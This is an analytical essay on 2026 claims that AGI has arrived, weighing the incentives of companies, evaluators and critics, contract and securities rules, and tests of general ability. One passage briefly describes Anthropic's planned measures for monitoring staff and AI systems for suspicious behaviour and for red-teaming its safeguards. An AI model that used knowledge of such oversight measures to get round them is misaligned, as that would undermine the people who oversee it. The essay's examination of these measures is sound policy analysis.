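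Agreement among forecasters would be stronger evidence if they included people with different information and opposite interests, such as economists who study adoption and engineers who build the models. Scoring forecasts about work as well as tests would also help. For example, Lifland and Erdil could each predict the share of a company's accounting or customer service that AI will handle without supervision in two years. Their answers should differ more than their benchmark predictions do, so at most one could be close.

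## How incentives shape AGI claims

Many people who make claims about AGI stand to gain money, influence or reputation if others believe them. Companies are usually suspected of exaggerating, but in 2026 Anthropic had reasons both to play up and to play down how much AI was speeding up its research, and its public statements pointed both ways.

### Who gains if AGI seems close

Investors buy shares in AI companies mainly for what they expect those companies to earn later. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's recurring revenue at $47 billion a year when private investors valued the company at $965 billion, about 20 times as much. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most office work can justify that price more easily than someone who expects slightly better chatbots. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company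 at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI is preparing an offering too. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had recently submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, and added that "it may be a while". Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era while his company was getting ready to sell shares, which gave him a motive to make that claim whether or not it was true.

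Huang has an interest in selling chips. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he called the AGI milestone senseless on an August 26 earnings call, said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, and stressed that customers needed more computing power to earn more from AI. Eleven days later he announced that AGI had arrived, without limiting the claim to certain tasks. Roytburg notes that Huang first wrote that Astra was trained on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted that post and changed the number to 100,000. His view of AGI changed between the earnings call and the announcement, but he promoted Nvidia's chips both times.

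AGI claims probably help with recruiting as well. A researcher who believes that one of a few companies will soon build AGI has a strong reason to work at one of them instead of at a university, and employees who own shares gain when the valuation goes up. There is less evidence for this motive than for the others.

The AI Now Institute argues that AGI claims also carry political influence. It says the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into computing and gives governments an excuse to leave today's AI unregulated, on the grounds that the race can't be stopped. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed by its own standards after the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly because it feared falling behind Japan.

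The institute also thinks that warnings of catastrophe help the industry, because they make AI look powerful and encourage an arms race with China. The warnings may have that effect, but it is a poor guide to whether they are sincere or correct. If promises and warnings both count as marketing, so does anything else a company could say about powerful AI. A better question is what someone gives up by issuing a warning. Amodei's call for a slowdown would require a large sacrifice if Anthropic slowed down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, which makes the sacrifice much smaller.

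### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care about when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

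The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute over rights worth billions. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had instead used a financial test, which protected investors but did not measure general intelligence. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion.

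| Date | What Microsoft would lose at AGI | How the companies would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's charter gave only a general definition |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | The same | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Its exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would end by 2030 anyway) | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it |
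| April 2026 | Nothing | No test needed |

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Under the current terms, which Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

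Microsoft and OpenAI had sufficient commercial reason to rewrite their contract, so the new terms don't imply that either company thought AGI was near. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies, and Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) recalls that Microsoft had "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

While the clause was in force, OpenAI could escape obligations by declaring AGI, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to object. From October 2025, the expert panel also had to confirm any declaration, so a confirmed one would have been good evidence of AGI. By September 2026, Brockman had no contractual reason to announce AGI and no longer had one to be careful about claiming it. No panel would examine what he said, and Microsoft, which now profits from OpenAI mainly as a shareholder, had little reason to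 contradict him.

### When a company gains by saying less

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years of progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

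*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic's policy calls for once the company reaches the threshold. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, and wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined. These measures are expensive, so a company in this position has a reason to conclude that it has not quite reached the threshold.

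| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| October 26 | S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment to the S-1 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
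| November 9 | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the S-1 | It has met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall pace |

The public knows about the private version because METR read it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity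 in November, thought Anthropic had crossed it by then.

The August statement was therefore probably true, but it left out that Anthropic itself thought it might be wrong, which readers would have wanted to know. Coverage repeated the reassuring version. For example, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

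A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by changing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a laboratory's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects a laboratory to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hadn't.

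In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected, without waiting for proof. Its policy allows this, and the approach makes sense when benchmark scores confirm an acceleration only after the research has happened. But Anthropic made the declaration quietly. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

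Anthropic's incentives had changed by then, because faster research is a drawback in a safety report but attracts investors in a share offering. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in the S-1 that it plans to "close the loop" of self-improvement and will lose to its rivals if it fails. New evidence could also explain the change, since METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. Public information doesn't show whether the incentives or the new evidence mattered more.

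### What the law punishes

Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important fact. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable as well, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, and a wilful lie can bring up to five years in prison. (The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also mentions a "criminal offense", but that refers only to claiming that regulators have approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus.)

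These rules encourage companies to list every danger they can think of. Writing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold protects a company if it does meet the threshold and carries almost no risk if it doesn't, so such wording is weak evidence. The later wording, that Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", is much better evidence of what the company believed, because it reports a decision. It is less useful as evidence about AI, because the decision is based on a forecast, and investors can rarely win a case over an honest forecast that turns out wrong.

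Marketing is harder to punish because it is vaguer. Securities law covers the video Anthropic showed investors, but Amodei said in it only that an "age of miracles" was possible "if we do this right". Courts usually treat such hopes as sales talk. Huang's post on X would count as securities fraud only if it was false and mattered to investors, and if he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. He didn't define AGI, so nobody could prove the post false.

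Penalties for a misleading safety report are smaller. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. It excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that has just raised $81.3 billion. A carefully worded understatement such as "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably not be fined anyway. Anthropic's stock market listing may do more than SB 53 to keep its safety reports accurate, because shareholders can now sue over a fraudulent one.

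### Evaluators, critics, rivals and the press

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but its independence has varied between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The next month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they made minor changes at its suggestion without altering any conclusion. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say where the redactions mattered.

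METR needs access to the AI companies, which gives it a reason to be gentle with them, but its work also attracts more attention if AI is advancing dangerously fast. METR risked losing access by criticizing Anthropic's August report, so fear of losing access can't explain the criticism. A wish for attention could explain it, and readers should allow for that possibility just as they do for Huang's interest in selling chips.

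Critics have interests too. Marcus fairly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, but Marcus has built much of his own public reputation on doubting the technology. The AI Now Institute campaigns against the power of AI companies, and it sometimes stretches its evidence. For example, it cites the AAAI survey to argue that researchers reject the idea that AGI is just around the corner. In that survey, 84% said that neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI, but the survey had no question about when AGI would arrive.

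A rival laboratory usually gains by denying that a competitor has reached AGI, so its praise for the competitor is stronger evidence than its criticism. This is less true when both companies are selling shares, because excitement about one company's model can raise the value of the other. News outlets need readers, and both admiring and mocking stories attract them. Readers can learn from TechSpot's headline about Huang "selling GPUs" why he might exaggerate, but not what Astra can do.

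### How much to discount a claim

How much to discount a claim that AGI has arrived depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is AGI, under an agreed definition. Suppose also that an executive with shares to sell would say "AGI is here" 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, the model would be AGI in 100, and the executive would say so in 90 of them. The executive would also say so in 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 announcements, 90 would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

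Now suppose an independent tester would say it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. That gives 90 correct announcements and 90 wrong ones, and the listener's belief should rise to 50%. In general,

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false).

The ratio in brackets is 1.5 for the executive and 9 for the tester. A listener who dismissed the executive completely would have to think the ratio was 1, meaning that the executive was equally likely to make the claim whether or not it was true.

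| What the listener learns | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| The executive says AGI is here | 10% | 14% |
| The same, but fear of lawsuits cuts the chance of a false claim from 0.6 to 0.3 | 10% | 25% |
| The executive, given the chance, does not say it | 10% | 3% |
| Three executives say it, each judging independently | 10% | 27% |
| The tester says it | 10% | 50% |

Silence from someone so eager to claim AGI is more informative than the claim would be. The row with three executives assumes that they judge independently. Brockman and Huang were talking about the same model, which Brockman had helped build and Huang had supplied with chips, so the second announcement added little to the first. A speaker's record also helps in choosing the probabilities. By Fortune's count, Huang had already declared AGI twice before September, which suggests he would probably say it even if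 it were false.

The same method works for understatement. Suppose someone thought in August that there was a 50% chance Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the company had a 95% chance of denying this when it had not crossed the threshold and a 60% chance when it had, the denial should lower that person's estimate to 39%. These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to apply different standards to people one agrees with and everyone else.

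A speaker's motive matters much less when others can check the evidence. Anthropic released its proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its shares began trading. The timing was very convenient for the company, but a computer can verify every step of the proof. ARC Prize itself ran Astra on its games, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about the score.

A company's motives can still affect which evidence it publishes. OpenAI left its own test of economically valuable work out of Astra's launch materials, and readers cannot tell from the published scores how Astra did on it. Anthropic's redactions create the same problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

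Anthropic's November 10 decision is even harder to assess. METR could not publish some of the material, including the forecasts of how future models will perform, and Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. For now, outsiders can only treat the decision as the word of an interested party. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. That would let people with no stake in the company examine the forecasts, even if the details stayed secret from its competitors.

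## What would count as real progress, and how to assess a claim

Considering a speaker's interests helps a listener decide how far to trust a claim about AGI, but not what evidence would establish it. The disputes over AGI suggest that, to qualify as AGI, a system should handle a broad range of tasks without retraining, learn new skills as efficiently as people do, retain what it learns, stay reliable over long tasks, and do open-ended work that experts respect when they don't know who did it. Some definitions also require physical skill.

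### Measures and thresholds

Each criterion already has at least a rough measure. The thresholds below are suggestions and could reasonably be higher or lower, but people need to agree on them before they see the results.

| Criterion | Existing measure | Possible threshold | Result that would count against AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth without retraining | Google DeepMind's profile of ten mental faculties | One unmodified system beats the median adult on all ten | It falls clearly below the median on any of them |
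| Efficient learning | ARC Prize's games, which count the player's actions | On the day a new kind of test comes out, the system needs no more practice than the median person | It scores near zero, and only models built later do well |
| Retention | Repeated attempts at one game or job, with the network unchanged | After three months it has improved as much as a person who started on the same day | Its last attempts are no better than its first |
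| Reliability over long tasks | METR's time horizon | It succeeds at week-long tasks as often as skilled people do | It needs several attempts, or a person to catch its failures |
| Open-ended work | Expert reviews of agents' research papers, as in Kirgis's experiment | Experts who don't know which papers came from AI accept them as often as people's papers | They reject nearly all of them |
| Physical tasks, if the definition includes them | Wozniak's coffee test | It makes coffee in 20 unfamiliar kitchens as reliably as an adult visitor | It succeeds only in kitchens like those it trained in |

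Tests of open-ended work need large samples because expert judgment is noisy. If a conference accepts a quarter of the papers it receives, and an AI writes papers exactly as good as the average submission, reviewers would reject both of its first two papers 56% of the time (0.75²). They would reject its first ten only about 6% of the time, and its first 20 about 0.3%. The two rejections in Kirgis's experiment therefore prove little by themselves, and the reviewers' detailed criticisms are better evidence.

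In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets this threshold carefully, counting only growth above the previous peak so that a rebound from a deep recession would not win the bet. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The bet is about AI's effect on the economy, though, and AGI could arrive without causing growth that fast.

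Even a threshold set in advance can produce an unclear result. In January 2026 Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports the results as of August. AI had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also found proofs good enough for a top journal, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra was sure that no AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, but unsure whether one had organized a child's birthday party for 20. Two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about the party.

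Cotra also warned that her tasks, like those in many benchmarks, were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues is the most detailed plan for measuring breadth. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

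The framework distinguishes learning from memory, although the two are hard to test separately. An AI has failed at learning if it can't take in a correction, even if it recalls old facts perfectly, and at memory if it takes in the correction but loses it a week later.

Testing has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many kinds of task for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party audits the tasks and results.
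2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Testers work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

Burnell and colleagues think that a system below the median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work, while a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want to examine such a result further before drawing conclusions from it.

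Few adults would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would do so. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one adult in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A system that falls just below the median on one faculty could therefore still be more capable overall than most people.

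The main weakness of the framework is a lack of tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests that exist are public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests. They also acknowledge that researchers still need to learn how a weakness in each faculty affects real work, and they say a company should test a system on the actual job before using it.

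The framework also includes control of a body or robot in its "generation" category. Taken literally, this would add a physical test to a definition that is otherwise about thinking.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten achievements instead of measuring faculties. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected fast progress. On December 30, 2024, he bet Marcus that AI would be able to accomplish at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The loser will give to a charity of the winner's choice, with Marcus risking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000.

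A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. Developers may adapt an AI somewhat to each task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. Each task should require only modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has bothered to do it, as long as the judges consider it technically feasible.

At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%.

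The right-hand column of the table is an estimate, since the judges have not yet had to rule.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Open. GPT-5 was weak at visual processing in 2025, but newer models have overtaken it |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives, including what the text only implies | Probably within reach. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing |
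| 3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies, of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Doubtful. Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on one knowledge test, though a writer can look facts up |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly shown |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open. Software can check that a case exists, but lawyers have to judge the argument |
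| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Not shown. Astra fails about half of software tasks that take a person a week |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | Not shown |
| 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, because of this year's mathematics |
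| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Very probably feasible |

Task 10 has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

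Those proofs are far longer than anything the bet is likely to require. Marcus and Brundage later limited the task to proofs that depend only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or close to them. But the AI must convert all 20 papers, which come from different areas, and two successes with theorems the companies chose don't quite prove that it can. Axiom Math's agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so the judges may have to decide what happens if an AI fails because the paper is wrong.

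Task 9 depends more on interpretation, and a judge could reasonably rule either way. Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may be more than "little" human involvement, but OpenAI says that nearly all its October results came from a single prompt each. It is also unclear whether a proof qualifies, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a proof can settle a famous question without changing how scientists think.

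For task 4, Astra's efficiency in ARC Prize's games is good evidence about small puzzles. Other models' results in larger commercial games are more mixed. In June, according to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. But its training data may have included some of the many Pokémon guides online. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

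On tasks 7 and 8, Cotra said in August that AI agents' writing was still poor, and judged that AI had not yet written a text adventure as good as the best human ones.

Marcus credits AI with less than the table does. He wrote on September 3 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. An automated news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, says he granted Astra one or two of them a few days later, but his own post is the better source.

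### Why the list is useful but arbitrary

The list is useful because Marcus can't quietly replace it when AI improves. He published the tasks, the pass mark and the deadline three years in advance, and agreed to let other people judge. Few people on either side of the argument have committed themselves so clearly.

But the choice of tasks and the pass mark are both arbitrary. An AI that did everything except write great books, write great screenplays and make great discoveries would score seven, one too few for Brundage to win. He therefore needs AI to do at least one of those three things at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Roytburg uses the ten tasks to make the "well-educated adult" definition of AGI concrete, and reports that Halperin thinks "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by this standard. But hardly any well-educated adult could do eight of the tasks, and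 Marcus and Brundage say that only four are what one might expect of ordinary adults.

The list also leaves out much of what ordinary adults do, such as holding down a job for a year or organizing a child's party. Six of the ten tasks involve understanding stories or writing prose. None involves physical work, which Marcus and Brundage excluded partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Someone who knew more about nursing than novels would have chosen other tasks, on which the same AI might have done better or worse. Passing eight would be strong evidence of general ability, as both men agree, but passing fewer would not show that an AI lacks it.

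### A procedure for assessing a claim

Anyone can check a claim that a system is AGI in six steps:

1. Fix the definition, and keep to it when the results come in.
2. Identify the exact system, including its version, tools and settings.
3. Separate what the system has demonstrated from what people infer.
4. Check who ran each test, and under what conditions.
5. Look for failures as carefully as for successes.
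6. Ask what result the claimant would accept as a refutation.

The AGI Society has done much of this assessment for Astra. On September 10 it published a comparison of Astra's results against the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing.

### Applying it to GPT-6 Astra

The claim is hard to assess because, as the AGI Society points out, neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. People who agree with them may mean something different. Forrester, for example, also announced that AGI had arrived, but it meant "competent" AGI, which works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could meet that description without being general. It is fairest to judge Astra by each of the four families of definition in serious use.

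The claim is about Astra, the model OpenAI released on September 3, not every model OpenAI has. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which made the claim look stronger. But the AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra helped formalize and verify it. The society warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Patel made this mistake when he said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, unless he was also using the name for OpenAI's unreleased models.

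The same caution applies to the society's own table. For the Turing test, it lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from older models. GPT-6.2 Astra would very likely pass, since GPT-4.5 did, but that is an inference. Astra's scores also cannot support a claim that Brockman made in September, because they came later.

What Astra itself has demonstrated is impressive but uneven. The AGI Society lists these scores from OpenAI:

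| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

Judging by its scores, Astra is superb at hard mathematics but often fails at practical computer tasks. The claim that it has general intelligence is an inference from results like these. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson objects that the hype "moves far too quickly from performance on particular tests" to talk of an AGI era. Toby Walsh adds that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, the ability to reason about new problems and adapt efficiently.

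ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test of Astra itself, which makes that result the most trustworthy. OpenAI reported most of the others. Live Science wrote in October that independent researchers thought Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. That can't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, because neither harness included advice about the games, but it is a fair concern about tests that outsiders did not run. Conditions also differed between Astra and people. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so its experiment in which Astra wrote its own software measured the model and its tools together.

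Mistakes about test conditions spread easily. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra with an older model without saying that the scores came from different harnesses. Early impressions may also have been biased, since Marcus complains that enthusiasts got to try Astra before its release and sceptics did not.

A search for Astra's failures turns up several. It lost ground on one test of professional work, its ARC-AGI-3 score was more than a third lower with the standard harness, and it failed more than half the time on AutomationBench. When Astra launched, Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew whether it could handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

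The best places to look for such errors are messy experiments with no answer key. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. That episode dates from July, before Astra. We would learn more about Astra's generality from repeating these experiments with it than from another mathematics score.

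Brockman has not said what would prove him wrong. He told Stratechery that AGI is "almost this blurry thing", which is too vague for any result to refute. But his criterion that a system can learn from its user and adapt is testable. An employer could give Astra and a new employee the same job for three months and count how often a manager has to correct each of them. If the employee needs far fewer corrections by the end and Astra needs as many as in its first week, Astra has not met Brockman's criterion.

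In March Huang accepted building a billion-dollar company as the test, but he did not mention it in September. Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one exists.

### A verdict under each definition

| Family of definition | Verdict on Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value: outperforms people at most valuable work | Not met, on present evidence | Weaker results on professional work, and no sign that employers prefer it to people for most jobs |
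| Learning efficiency: acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently | Met for small games, not shown beyond them | ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and cover few human skills |
| Mental abilities: matches a well-educated adult across the board | Probably not met | Doubts about lasting memory, and no published profile |
| Rank among skilled people: at least the median on most mental tasks ("Competent AGI") | Undecided | Far above the median in some fields, untested in many others |

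The verdict on mental abilities is the least certain of the three negative ones. Hendrycks and colleagues give no score for Astra. Astra's notes are an improvement on GPT-5, which scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but graders would have to decide whether looking something up in a file counts as remembering it. If they said yes, Astra might score far higher than GPT-5, though to pass it would still need full marks on the other nine abilities.

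Brockman's claim is most defensible under the last definition, which allows a system to have gaps. Astra already surpasses most skilled adults in mathematics and computer security. To find out whether it reaches the median on *most* mental tasks, testers would need to draw a few hundred tasks at random from ordinary professional jobs, give them to Astra and to people who do those jobs, and have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. The sample should include tasks that take weeks and tasks that require learning something new, because Astra is most likely to fall short on those.
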